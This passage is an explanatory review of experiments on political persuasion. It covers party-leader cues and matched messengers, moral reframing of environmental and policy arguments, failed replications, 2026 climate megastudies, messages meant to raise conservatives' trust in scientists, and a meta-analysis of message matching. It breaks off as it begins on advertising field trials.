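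Some of the Covid evidence suggests that people followed party cues instead of reasoning about the vaccine themselves. James Druckman, one of the researchers on the Republican endorsement study, said in Northwestern University's *Want to vaccinate more Americans?* (2021) that respondents followed Republican cues "because they would do what they were told." In the study itself, Pink and colleagues found that the endorsement's effect went along with a stronger belief that Republican politicians wanted people to get vaccinated. People are not always good at explaining their own decisions, but neither finding suggests that respondents had thought harder about the vaccine.

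Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) came closer to separating the two explanations in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. They tested 48 messages on 24 policy issues and told some people that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite view. Knowing the leader's position changed people's opinions, but the arguments persuaded them about as much as without it. The researchers conclude in Rand, *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, that people treated the leader's view and the argument as "two separate pieces of evidence". Brailey and Kelly reanalyzed the data in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found the results held up.

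If an opposing leader doesn't stop people from considering an argument, a friendly speaker may not make them much more open to it. But the leaders in this experiment didn't deliver the arguments, and the issues were policies rather than disputed facts about risk, so a listener might still dismiss a climate study because of who is presenting it.

To settle the question, researchers would have to vary the strength of the argument as well as the speaker, and include speakers who give an opinion with no argument at all. These invented figures show the percentage of listeners who would agree under each explanation:

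| | Opinion only | Weak argument | Strong argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched speaker | 40 | 41 | 44 |
| Matched speaker, if listeners give the argument a fairer hearing | 40 | 41 | 56 |
| Matched speaker, if the speaker replaces the argument | 52 | 53 | 56 |

An experiment that used only the strong argument would show a 12-point benefit under either explanation. The weak argument and the bare opinion distinguish the two, because a listener who is following the speaker will agree with those too. None of the experiments with matched speakers described here included all three. On the available evidence, replacement better explains the results for party endorsements, while the experiments with professors and with Collins fit either explanation.

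Following a trusted speaker can be reasonable, and people may also learn things from their own group that have nothing to do with loyalty. *Partisan differences in healthcare decision-making* (2026) describes an experiment with 579 Democrats and Republicans that removes the speaker. Participants estimate how common certain Covid experiences were among members of one party, then see a survey figure. This design can help show whether people give more weight to facts about their own side when no admired leader is telling them what to do.

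### Finding the speakers

Experiments can use fictional professors, but a real campaign needs real speakers, who are easier to find for some subjects than for others. Chu and colleagues cite a survey in which 76 percent of American doctors said they believed in God, so a health department should have little trouble finding religious doctors who support vaccination. Republican politicians willing to defend climate science are scarcer. They risk their careers by doing so, which makes them persuasive but also discourages others from joining them.

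The audience must also trust the speaker's motives. In 2007 Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, ordered HPV vaccination for schoolgirls, and observers thought his support might soften opposition in other states. As Kahan and colleagues recount, it then emerged that Merck, the vaccine's manufacturer, had contributed to his re-election campaign. The state legislature overturned the order. Perry shared the audience's values, but people now had a reason to think he was speaking for Merck.

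It may be easier to keep an issue from dividing people than to reduce the division later. In *A Tale of Two Vaccines—and Their Science Communication Environments*, Kahan and Landrum (2017) argue that institutions that communicate science should be responsible for preventing conflicts like the one over the HPV vaccine. Parents who hear about a vaccine from their child's pediatrician don't need a politician from their own party to endorse it.

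## Experiments that change the moral argument

A communicator who can't find a speaker the audience trusts can still change the argument. One way is moral reframing, which means arguing for a position by appealing to the values of its usual opponents.

### Care and purity

Environmental campaigns may have appealed mainly to liberals. In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) had raters score 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces on how much they drew on each of the five moral foundations. Both the videos and the opinion pieces drew most on care and least on purity. In another of their studies, liberals judged a man who threw away a plastic bottle less moral than one who recycled it, while conservatives judged the two about equally moral. Feinberg and Willer reasoned that conservatives might also come to see the environment as a moral issue if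 someone described it in terms of purity.

Researchers recruited 308 Americans through the classified advertising website Craigslist. Some read an opinion piece that appealed to care, some read one that appealed to purity, and the rest read a history of neckties. The purity piece told readers to "regard the pollution of the places we live in to be disgusting".

| | Care piece | Purity piece |
|---|---|---|
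| Problem | People are harming and destroying the environment | The environment has become polluted and contaminated |
| What to do | Care for it and protect it | Clean it and purify it |
| Pictures | Tree stumps, a barren coral reef, land cracked by drought | Smog over a city, a person drinking contaminated water, a forest full of garbage |

Conservatives who read the purity piece scored 0.60 points higher on a scale of environmental attitudes than those who read the care piece, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. Liberals scored about the same whichever piece they read. Among readers of the purity piece, liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in their attitudes. Conservatives who read it also scored 0.42 points higher on belief in global warming, the measure closest to perceived risk, than those who read about neckties, but still lower than liberals.

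The conservatives in this comparison weren't very conservative. Participants averaged 3.06 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). The results for conservatives are estimates for someone one standard deviation above that average, at about 4.4, where 4 is the midpoint. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people just right of center than about committed conservatives.

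The two pieces also differed in the problems they described as well as in their moral language. A picture of someone drinking contaminated water shows a danger to health, which is a matter of care as much as purity, and it may alarm a reader who has never thought much about coral reefs. The purity piece also disgusted its readers more, especially the conservatives. Feinberg and Willer found that this disgust statistically accounted for part of the piece's effect, but disgust at garbage in a forest is not evidence about whether humans are warming the planet.

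### Other issues, and an argument for liberals

In 2015 the same two researchers tried the method on four political issues, two of them with arguments meant to win over liberals. Each experiment had about 260 to 310 participants, who rated their support for the policy on a five-point scale.

| Policy | Reframed argument | Audience | Effect on the audience's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Uninsured people mean more infected and diseased Americans (purity) | Conservatives | 0.38 higher than after a fairness argument |
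| High military spending | The military helps disadvantaged people to get ahead (fairness) | Liberals | 0.52 higher than after an argument from loyalty and authority |
| Same-sex marriage | Same-sex couples are patriotic Americans (loyalty) | Conservatives | 0.58 higher than after a fairness argument, 0.52 higher than after an article on skiing |
| English as the official language | Immigrants who learn English face less discrimination (fairness) | Liberals | 0.42 higher than after an article on neckties |

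The comparison with the skiing article matters because, without it, a difference between conservatives' responses to the loyalty and fairness arguments might simply mean that the fairness argument had annoyed them. The experiment on official English also measured how strongly each participant valued fairness. The fairness argument raised support only among participants who valued fairness highly. This is better evidence for a moral match than a difference between liberals and conservatives.

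All four results favor reframing, but three of them are barely statistically significant. The margin of error for same-sex marriage, compared with the skiing article, runs from 0.02 to 1.02 points. For the Affordable Care Act it runs from 0.03 to 0.72, and for official English from 0.07 to 0.77. Small experiments that barely reach significance tend to overestimate effects, because the same experiment with slightly worse luck would have found no significant effect.

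People rarely think to reframe a moral argument to fit the listener's values. The researchers asked 93 liberals to write a case for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and offered the writers of effective arguments a chance to win $50. Only 9 percent appealed to a value that conservatives hold more strongly than liberals, while 34 percent contradicted one, for example by telling readers to keep their religion out of the law. Among conservatives asked to persuade liberals to make English the official language, only 8 percent appealed to liberal values. Yet when other participants saw a reframed argument next to an ordinary one, 64 percent of liberals and 85 percent of conservatives picked the reframed one as more persuasive.

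### Patriotism and the climate

Christopher Wolsko, a psychologist at Oregon State University's Cascades campus, and two former students, Hector Ariceaga and Jesse Seiden, applied the idea to climate change in 2016. In OSU-Cascades' *Framing discourse around conservative values shifts climate change attitudes*, Wolsko said attitudes change when communicators "re-frame issues to be more inclusive" of diverse values.

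His team combined several binding values in one message, urging readers to "take pride in the American tradition of performing one's civic duty" by looking after the land. The alternative message was an appeal to reduce harm to the environment. After the patriotic message, liberals and conservatives differed less in their attitudes to climate change, their intentions to conserve resources and their donations to environmental protection. The donation result is the most impressive because it involved giving away money, not just answering a question.

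### Reframing an attack on a candidate

In *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, Völkel and Feinberg (2016) used the method to turn voters against their own side's candidate. About ten weeks before the 2016 presidential election, 397 Americans read a message attacking Donald Trump. Some read that he had been disloyal to the country by dodging the draft and encouraging Russian spies, and others read that he had been unfair by discriminating against Muslims. Conservatives put their likelihood of voting for him at 56 out of 100 after the loyalty message and 75 after the fairness message.

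A second experiment, with 392 people, did the same with Hillary Clinton. Liberals put their likelihood of voting for her at 63 after reading that she had taken millions from Wall Street banks for speeches, and at 76 after reading that she had failed American personnel in Benghazi. But they were equally willing to accept her as president after either message.

In Völkel and Feinberg's experiment, conservatives given the loyalty message supported Trump 19 points less than those given the fairness message. That gap is large, but it comes from only 85 conservatives, and the margin of error runs from 6 to 32 points. The experiment also had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the gap arose because the loyalty message hurt Trump and how much because the fairness message helped him. The fairness message could have helped because it criticized his call for a temporary ban on Muslims from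 certain countries, a proposal some conservatives may have liked.

The messages also made different accusations. A voter who learns that a candidate avoided military service may reasonably take that fact into account. The experiment shows that campaigners should choose accusations their audience cares about, but not that the same facts persuade better in different moral language.

### The retests

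*Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?* (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023) came closer to testing the moral language by itself. In a preregistered experiment, 705 American adults read a short message asking them to protect the environment by recycling, consuming less and driving less. One group read only this message, while three other groups read versions with added wording about loyalty to the country, respect for authority or the purity of nature. In a pilot study, about two-thirds of readers matched each version with the value the researchers intended.

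None of the additions narrowed the political divide. Compared with the plain message, they made conservatives no more likely to say they would do things such as composting and turning off lights, or to ask for information about protecting the environment.

The experiment is more conclusive about the purity message than about the loyalty message. After the plain message, people's intentions were 0.15 points lower for each step toward the conservative end of a seven-point political scale. Removing this political divide would have required a change of +0.15. The purity message produced a change of −0.03, with a margin of error from −0.13 to +0.08, so it might have halved the divide but very probably didn't remove it. The loyalty message's range reached +0.14, so it might have removed almost all of the divide.

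The patriotic climate message has fared worse. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) preregistered a replication of Wolsko's work in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*. Appeals to conservative values didn't bridge the divide in attitudes or intentions in either of their two studies, according to FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Kim and colleagues also mention an unpublished preregistered study from 2018 in which Crawford failed to reproduce the key findings of one of Wolsko's experiments.

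Some retests have succeeded. Kim and colleagues cite a study in Turkey in which a purity message reduced the political divide in environmental attitudes. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) lists several other successes, including reframed videos about face masks that weakened American conservatives' anti-mask beliefs for at least a week. It also lists failures on other issues.

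### Measuring people's values instead of guessing them

Most of these experiments assumed that conservatives hold conservative values. *Green and Good?* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 715 American adults, measured values directly with a questionnaire on the five moral foundations. Participants then read a short introduction to human-caused climate change, either alone or with an argument based on one of the foundations.

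People who read an argument that matched their values were no more supportive of climate policies than people who read the introduction alone, and they didn't rate it as significantly more convincing or memorable. But people who placed little value on loyalty rated the loyalty argument as less effective than the introduction alone, and people who placed little value on care rated the care argument as less effective too.

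A mismatched argument lowered readers' opinions of the message but not their support for climate policy, and the other three values showed no such pattern. Each version had only about 120 readers, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from matching. Still, if matching had effects as large as those in the early experiments, some sign of them should have appeared.

A larger experiment in Norway suggests that people can like an argument matched to their values without changing their minds. *Can moral framing reduce climate change polarization?* describes a survey in which 3,868 people responded to several appeals for cutting emissions. People who valued care and equality agreed with every appeal. People who put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity tended to disagree with all but one, which appealed to the national interest and respect for local communities. They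 liked that appeal, and the two groups were less divided over it than over the others. But reading a morally framed appeal had no effect on people's broader attitudes to climate change.

A conservative farmer can agree that climate policy should respect rural communities and remain just as doubtful that the climate is in danger. If the Norwegian researchers had asked only whether people agreed with the appeal, they could have reported that moral framing reduces polarization even if people were still as divided about the danger.

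### Why the results differ

Kim and colleagues suggest that appealing to one value at a time may be too weak, since Wolsko's message combined several. That could explain their own result and the one in *Green and Good?*, but not the failure to replicate Wolsko's result. It also doesn't fit Feinberg and Willer's original experiment, in which an appeal to purity alone worked.

The difference in comparison messages is a more promising explanation. Feinberg and Willer's original experiment compared an illustrated article about pollution with an illustrated article about habitat destruction and with one about neckties, so the subject, pictures and emotions changed along with the moral value. In the retest, Kim and colleagues compared a plain environmental message with the same message plus a few moral phrases, so little changed besides the value. If the original effect was real, it may have come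 from the pictures of filth and contaminated water.

Feinberg and Willer explain other failures similarly. According to Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, they think a reframed message works only if it stirs the right moral emotions and sounds right to the listener. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a critic can't know that a message was badly written until it fails. The explanation would be more convincing if the researchers had independent judges rate how natural each message sounded, and used those ratings to predict which ones would work.

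*Green and Good?* suggests two more reasons. Americans may now have firmer opinions about climate change than they did at the time of the first experiments, and many participants already supported climate policies so strongly that their support could increase only a little. The first reason is possible, although Feinberg and Willer already described increasing polarization in 2013. The second applies mainly to liberals, but reframing is supposed to persuade conservatives.

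### Do conservatives care less about care?

There is also a problem with the theory itself. Reframing depends on something like the claim that conservatives value purity more than care, but moral foundations research shows only that conservatives value purity more than liberals do.

Suppose liberals rate the importance of care at 5 out of 6 and purity at 2.5, while conservatives rate care at 4.7 and purity at 4. These conservatives still put care first, so an argument about harm to wildlife should suit them at least as well as an argument about filth, even though purity looks like the way to reach them because the two groups differ most on it.

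*The Argument and Some Objections*, a set of notes on moral psychology, argues against Feinberg and Willer that if liberals and conservatives value care about equally, a mismatch with conservatives' values can't explain why a care message would fail to persuade them. The notes draw on a large review of earlier studies, which found that conservatives tended to score lower than liberals on care and fairness, but mostly by small amounts.

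The notes also give a reason to doubt that the standard questionnaire can compare the two groups at all. Respondents rate, for instance, how much it matters whether someone "violated standards of purity and decency". A churchgoer may think of sexual conduct and an atheist of food hygiene. They could therefore give the same score without sharing a value, or different scores only because they read the question differently.

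Feinberg and Willer could reply that conservatives have heard the care argument from environmentalists so often that they have stopped listening, whereas the purity argument is new to them. Their 2015 experiment on military spending counts somewhat against this, because the novelty of the fairness argument didn't explain its effect on liberals once the researchers accounted for moral fit.

Feinberg and Willer accept that conservatives may instead have assumed a fellow conservative wrote the purity piece. An argument could then seem agreeable without matching the listener's most important value.

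### The cost of a wrong guess

New evidence supports the objection that liberals and conservatives have much the same moral priorities. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 3,455 people. They preregistered two of them, using samples that matched the census and had equal numbers from each side of politics. Care was the top moral value for most liberals and most conservatives.

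Reinero and colleagues found that matching a climate message to each person's top value modestly increased outcomes such as concern about the climate and support for climate policy among people across the political spectrum. But messages based on the wrong top value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

This counts against the usual form of moral reframing, which sends a purity message to conservatives as a group. If most conservatives put care first, the message won't suit most of its intended audience, and the people it doesn't suit are also the most likely to react badly. A campaign that knows only how its audience votes would do better to talk about care.

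The finding also makes the benefit of personal matching harder to interpret. Most people put care first, so a personalized message would usually have been a care message, which environmentalists were already writing. To show that the matching itself helped, researchers would have to check whether people who put another value first responded better to messages about that value than to messages about care.

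Reinero and colleagues found a benefit from matching, but *Green and Good?* did not. Reinero and colleagues had almost five times as many participants, so they could detect smaller effects. They also matched each message to the value a person ranked highest. *Green and Good?* assigned arguments at random and looked at how strongly each reader held the value the argument appealed to, so a reader who valued loyalty highly might still have cared more about fairness. Both studies found that a mismatch can do harm, which is a reason for caution in real campaigns, where communicators rarely have questionnaire answers from every reader.

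### Persuaded, but less willing to compromise

Even a persuasive moral argument may make a dispute harder to settle. In three experiments published in 2022 (with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 participants), Kodapanakkal and colleagues tested arguments against surveillance systems for fighting crime and algorithms that help companies choose whom to hire on American adults. Some participants read moral arguments, for example that a hiring algorithm is biased and harms people. Others read practical arguments that the technology is expensive and inefficient. A comparison group read only a neutral description.

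Moral and practical arguments turned people against the technologies by similar amounts (d between 0.42 and 0.78). But people who had read a moral argument were more likely to say that their opinion reflected their core beliefs about right and wrong (d between 0.16 and 0.55), while those who had read a practical argument were slightly less likely to say so.

The third experiment also measured willingness to compromise. Compared with people who had read the neutral description, those who had read the moral argument gave more support to a political candidate who refused to make concessions (d = 0.22). In a negotiation game with money at stake, they were less willing to choose a policy that gave something to an opponent (d = 0.16). These effects are small, and the moral argument didn't significantly reduce support for a candidate who was willing to compromise.

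Anger and disgust may be part of the reason, since the moral arguments provoked more of both. Feinberg and Willer's purity piece also provoked disgust, which partly explained its effect. If the same thing happens with climate change, a purity message could persuade some conservatives that the environment matters while making them less patient with anyone who disagrees. That could make things worse by Kahan's standard of reducing antagonism.

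However, Kodapanakkal and colleagues tested moral arguments on fairly new issues, and they measured the effect of moral language in general, not of matching it to the reader's values. *Green and Good?* did test matched messages, on climate, and found little hostility. People who read an argument that fitted their values weren't significantly angrier at those who disagreed with them about the environment. The fairness argument did have a divisive effect, but on conservatives, for whom it was mismatched. It made them less willing to have people who disagreed with them in their lives, for example as their children's teacher, while it made extremely liberal participants more willing.

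In the experiments on surveillance and hiring, practical arguments changed people's opinions about as much as moral arguments did, without making people see the issue in more moral terms. A communicator who wants two hostile groups to agree on a policy should probably try an argument about cost before one about purity.

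## Replications at scale and pooled results

Most experiments on value-matched messages have had a few hundred participants, and each used its own message, comparison group and questions. When one succeeds and another fails, the reason could be the moral value, the writing, the questions or luck. A megastudy removes much of this uncertainty by testing many messages in one large experiment, with the same control group and the same measures. Two megastudies on climate change appeared in January 2026. One tested whether well-known messages change what people think, and the other tested whether short exercises get people to act.

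### The ten most-cited climate messages

In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first ran five replications with 3,216 participants and found limited evidence that three highly cited strategies persuade people. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies together on 13,544 Americans.

The megastudy was a registered report, which means the journal reviewed the plan and agreed in advance to publish the results however they turned out. This guards against the common problem of failed studies going unpublished. The researchers also had no obvious wish to see the messages fail, because Jan Voelkel ran the earlier reframing experiments on Trump and Clinton, and Robb Willer helped to develop moral reframing. Willer describes the project as "essentially auditing the published literature" in the Stanford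 Woods Institute for the Environment's *How to talk about climate change across political divides*.

According to an online summary of *A registered report megastudy*, the researchers let the original authors revise their messages, which makes it harder to blame a weak result on poor adaptation. The messages had larger effects than in the five replications, and the more heavily revised ones tended to do better. But with only ten messages, the correlation between revision and effect (r = .29) could easily be due to chance.

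Six of the ten messages significantly changed more than one attitude, by between 1 and 4 percentage points. None increased donations to environmental causes. The summary singles out five messages:

| Message | Notable effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Largest rise in belief in climate change (3.12), but donations fell by 3.95 |
| Purity | Largest rise in concern (2.47) |
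| System preservation | Largest rise in intentions to act politically (3.67) |
| Warmth | Concern fell by 0.76 |
| Gains | Republicans' donations fell |

Two of these should suit conservatives. The purity message follows Feinberg and Willer's approach and is an appeal to keep American land pure. The system preservation message presents environmental protection as defending the American way of life. If matching makes such messages work, both should have moved Republicans more than Democrats. Voelkel and colleagues found that persuasiveness varied little between the parties, which they consider inconsistent with theories that predict different effects for targeted messages.

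The parties did differ somewhat. The summary reports significant differences in 12 of 90 tests, when chance alone would produce about 4 or 5. A difference between parties is also harder to detect than an overall effect, because its margin of error is twice as wide when the parties are equal in size. The tests could therefore have missed a message that worked a point better on Republicans, though they should have detected one that worked only on Republicans.

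People's existing concern about climate change affected how they responded to the messages in 26 of the 90 tests, more often than their party did. Those who were already concerned tended to respond more, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade skeptics.

The message that changed beliefs most was about scientific consensus, and didn't appeal to any particular group's values. According to ScienceUpFirst, an initiative against misinformation, it stressed that scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and warned readers about fake debates that undermine this agreement. The result fits van der Linden's view that consensus messages don't polarize the parties. The effect was 3 points, which also fits Kahan's complaint that people have oversold these messages.

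Voelkel and colleagues couldn't say much about why the better messages worked, because each changed several things at once, such as patriotism, disgust and the feeling that climate change was personally relevant. The purity message may have worked partly through disgust, as Feinberg and Willer's original did. A match with conservative values is a less likely explanation, because the message moved both parties about equally.

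### What a 3-point effect does to a 22-point gap

According to the summary, the 3.12-point rise in belief equals about 14 percent of the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which puts the gap at about 22 points. The message would have narrowed the gap by that share only if Democrats' belief had stayed the same.

Suppose that Democrats score 85 out of 100 for belief in climate change and Republicans score 63, and that the parties are equal in size. These invented scores show what different messages could do:

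| | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 85 | 63 | 74 | 22 |
| Both parties move by 3 | 88 | 66 | 77 | 22 |
| Only Republicans move by 3 | 85 | 66 | 75.5 | 19 |
| Democrats move by 5, Republicans by 1 | 90 | 64 | 77 | 26 |

A message that moves both parties by 3 points leaves the gap at 22. Moving only Republicans narrows the gap but raises the average by half as much. The last message widens the gap but raises the average by 3 points, the same as the message that moves both parties equally, so a researcher who reported only average belief couldn't tell the two apart.

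A campaign that needs a majority for a climate law should want the message that produces the highest average. Kahan is more concerned with the gap, so he should prefer the message that moves only Republicans. Even that message leaves a gap of 19 points. Closing the gap would take more than seven such messages, assuming their effects added up and did not wear off.

### A purity exercise that raised money

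The two megastudies' results on donations seem to conflict. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 short exercises on 31,324 US residents. Researchers from many institutions had proposed the exercises. A control group watched a video about tying knots. Afterwards, everyone could take actions such as signing a petition, writing to a politician and donating to an environmental organization.

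Matthew Feinberg, Kylie Fuller and Willer designed the purity exercise. Participants read about America's "pristine nature", then wrote two sentences on how pure the country's natural treasures should remain. They saw the polluted air of the Great Smoky Mountains and the burning giant trees of Sequoia National Park and rated their feelings of impurity and disgust. They then considered how sinful it would be to lose such places and wrote about how Americans were failing to protect them.

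This exercise increased donations the most, by 7 points on a 100-point scale (margin of error 4 to 10). It also raised Republicans' "financial advocacy" by 7 points (margin of error 2 to 11), but that score combines donations with a commitment to move money out of banks that invest in fossil fuels, so it doesn't show that Republicans in particular donated more.

Goldwert and colleagues found an increase in donations and Voelkel and colleagues did not, most likely because the purity exercise asked much more of people than a short message does. It took four or five minutes, made them put their views in writing and ended by urging them to act. Someone who has just written that the country is failing its sacred places may feel awkward about giving nothing a few minutes later, and may also have guessed what the researchers were hoping for.

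Another possible reason is that participants gave away money that Goldwert's team supplied, which is easier than giving their own. But Voelkel and colleagues also used a donation task with real money, so this explains the difference only if the terms were more generous in one study. The results don't strictly conflict, because the one exercise that raised donations was longer than any of the ten short messages that didn't.

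The purity exercise also did little to narrow the gap between the parties. It raised financial advocacy among Democrats too, by 5 points, according to supplementary tables from Goldwert and Vlasceanu. After adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, the effect on Republicans was only about 1 point larger (margin of error −5 to +7).

The same tables show how four other exercises affected each party. Public awareness covers actions such as sharing a video or committing to attend a march, and political action covers petitions, letters and support for climate-friendly politicians.

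| Effect in points out of 100 | Public awareness: Democrats | Public awareness: Republicans | Political action: Democrats | Political action: Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity of American nature | +6 | +5 | +3 | +4 |
| Patriotism | +4 | −2 | +3 | 0 |
| Politicians from both parties | +6 | −3 | +3 | −2 |
| Economic and health benefits | +4 | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Power of collective action | +9 | +4 | +4 | +1 |

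None of the Republican figures in the table is statistically significant, though both purity figures come close. The purity exercise was unusual in affecting the two parties about equally. The patriotic exercise, which should suit conservatives at least as well, seems to have worked mainly on Democrats. It increased letter writing more than any other exercise, from 41 percent of participants to about 47 percent based on the published odds, but nothing in the table suggests that Republicans were responsible for the increase.

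The exercise with politicians from both parties is especially relevant to Kahan's proposal about messengers. Participants watched Republican senator Rob Portman and President Biden praise an infrastructure law, and learned that Republican leader Mitch McConnell had joined the celebrations. Democrats became more willing to raise public awareness, while Republicans became, if anything, less willing. The two effects differ by about 9 points, give or take 6, so a message meant to show agreement across party lines probably left the parties further apart. Biden's presence may have put Republicans off, as Democratic endorsers did in some of the vaccine experiments.

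Only one of the exercises aimed at conservatives or at both sides worked on Republicans, and it worked on Democrats as well. A campaigner could reasonably use it, but not to reduce polarization. The outcomes were actions and commitments, so they can't show whether anyone became a better judge of climate evidence or thought the danger was greater.

### Messages about scientists for conservatives

A tailored message could also help by making people trust the scientists who produce the evidence. Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2025), in *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA*, tested this in another registered report, with 7,800 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned only the conservatives to read one of five messages or none (Dolan, 2025, *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States*). Everyone then rated how credible and trustworthy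 they found several kinds of scientists.

The supplement by Gligorić and colleagues gives the wording of the five messages, which covered values, economic benefits, group norms and messengers. One said that scientists work to "conserve the order of the communities we love". The others said that scientists create jobs, that most conservatives have confidence in scientists, that respected conservatives such as Henry Kissinger relied on scientific advice, and that about 400,000 conservative scientists work in the United States.

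None of the messages raised trust. They worked no better on people who identified strongly as conservatives, even though these people should care most about protecting their standing in a group.

Gligorić and colleagues showed draft messages to 201 moderates and conservatives before running the experiment, which makes it harder to blame the failure on bad writing, as defenders of moral reframing sometimes do. These readers rated whether the messages were believable, accurate, true, easy to understand and likely to appeal to a conservative. The versions used in the experiment scored between about 3.2 and 3.7 out of 5. The scores combine all five qualities, so a clear and accurate message could score well without appealing much to conservatives.

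The messages were only two or three sentences long. If about half the participants were conservatives, roughly 650 conservatives read each message, so the experiment could have missed an effect as small as d = 0.1. There was also less distrust to overcome than people often assume. The most conservative participants rated their trust in scientists at an average of 4.93 out of 7, compared with 5.75 among the most liberal.

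Bastiaan Rutjens said in the University of Amsterdam's *Conservative Americans consistently distrust science* (2025) that stronger interventions should "make science truly personal". *Preregistration* (2026) sets out a megastudy of 20 other interventions, these aimed at raising trust in climate scientists. In one, readers take a quiz that shows which type of climate scientist they resemble. In another, the former Republican congressman Bob Inglis explains how he changed his mind about climate change.

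### Why one large review found a bigger effect

In contrast to these small effects, *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) found that matching works fairly well on average. This meta-analysis statistically combined the results of 702 experiments with 206,482 participants. Matching a message to people's goals, needs or values improved persuasion by an average of r = .20, with a margin of error from .18 to .22.

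That is equivalent to about d = 0.40. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, it would be an improvement of 10 points, far more than any message achieved in Voelkel and colleagues' experiment. Several differences between the studies could explain the larger effect.

One of them is the definition of a match. The meta-analysis includes moral reframing, but also advertisements that promote chocolate for its taste and granola bars for their nutritional value. In other experiments, researchers first put people in a particular frame of mind, then gave them a message that fit it. Matching worked better when researchers created the motivation (r = .22) than when they inferred it from something like group membership (r = .14, or a d of about 0.28). Sending a purity message to Republicans is an example of the second kind.

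The comparison message also matters. Suppose people score 50 with no message, 53 after a generic message, 54 after a matched message and 47 after a message that conflicts with their values. The matched message has the same effect in every case, but a researcher could report it as 7 points, 4 points or 1 point, depending on the comparison:

| Matched message compared with | Calculation | Apparent benefit |
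|---|---|---|
| A conflicting message | 54 − 47 | 7 points |
| No message | 54 − 50 | 4 points |
| A generic message | 54 − 53 | 1 point |

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found that matching a message to people's motivations had an average effect of r = .30 when compared with a message that conflicted with those motivations, and r = .17 when compared with a generic one. They point out that if most of the benefit comes from avoiding a conflicting message, a single generic message might work nearly as well at much lower cost.

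But the difference in comparison groups can't explain the whole discrepancy. In the meta-analysis, matching added an effect of r = .17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35, beyond whatever a generic message achieved. Voelkel and colleagues compared each message with a control group, so their estimates capture the message's full effect, including any benefit from matching. Their effects should therefore have been larger than those in the meta-analysis, but they were much smaller.

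Publication bias may account for some of the remaining difference. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues checked for it and found little evidence that it affected their main conclusion. Unpublished dissertations, for example, didn't report clearly smaller effects than published articles. However, many tests of whether a message worked better on the people it suited only just reached statistical significance, which can happen when researchers keep analyzing their data until they find a significant result. The review covers studies up to 2018, with an average of about 294 participants each, and most of the large preregistered tests of climate messages came later. The five replications by Voelkel and colleagues give reason to suspect that at least some well-known effects were overestimated.

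The outcomes differ too. Matching worked better for consumer choices than for health behavior, and it is probably easier to change someone's opinion of a yogurt than her view of climate change. She may never have thought about the yogurt, and her friends won't care what she thinks of it.

Effects also vary widely around the average. The reviewers estimate that the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from r = −.20 to above .50. They expect about one matched message in ten to do worse than its alternative by r = .20 or more. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues have shown that matching can help, but their average poorly predicts how a particular climate message will do.

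Studies of climate persuasion alone give a better forecast. In *Insights from 76 Climate Persuasion Tests*, Rolfe-Redding, Rode and Benedict report that the average message in US experiments had an effect equivalent to changing the mind of one person in 43, or about 2.3 percentage points. This is close to the middle of the range that Voelkel and colleagues found. Messages changed beliefs, such as whether the climate is changing, more than they changed support for policies such as limits on carbon.

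Rolfe-Redding and colleagues also report that Democrats and Republicans are equally open to persuasion, though they suggest that free-market policies and conservative messengers may be the best way to reach conservatives. No strategy was clearly best, and the evidence for their advice on conservatives is weak because they had too little data to determine which strategies suit which audiences.

### How long the effects last

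Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found that the benefits of matching declined substantially over time but, on average, didn't disappear. Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again after two weeks and detected no remaining effect of any exercise on climate advocacy.

Only about a quarter of the participants replied two weeks later, which doubled the margin of error, so small effects could have survived unnoticed. The most successful exercise, on the power of collective action, had originally raised public awareness advocacy by 10 points, with a margin of about 2 points either way. An effect that size should still have been visible with a margin of 4 points, so it had probably faded, at least among the people who replied. But half of the purity exercise's 6-point effect on financial advocacy could have remained without the researchers detecting it.

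Voelkel compares a short message to "a session of physical therapy", which does little unless the patient keeps going. Repeating a message might make its effect last, but participants in these experiments saw each message only once.

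## Field trials in advertising and canvassing, and messages personalized by AI

An advertising campaign can repeat a message many times, which survey experiments rarely do, but the message competes for attention with everything else on a person's screen. In the summer of 2019, Matthew Goldberg of the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and his colleagues used such a campaign to test climate messages designed for conservatives.

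### Advertising to Republicans in two districts

The researchers chose two congressional districts with a mix of Republican and Democratic voters, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta. According to The Journalist's Resource, they randomly selected ZIP codes in the districts and advertised there for a month on Facebook, YouTube and other websites. Grist reported that an advertising software company used statistical models to find conservatives with middling views on climate change and showed them the ads as often as possible. People in the advertising group received about seven videos on average.

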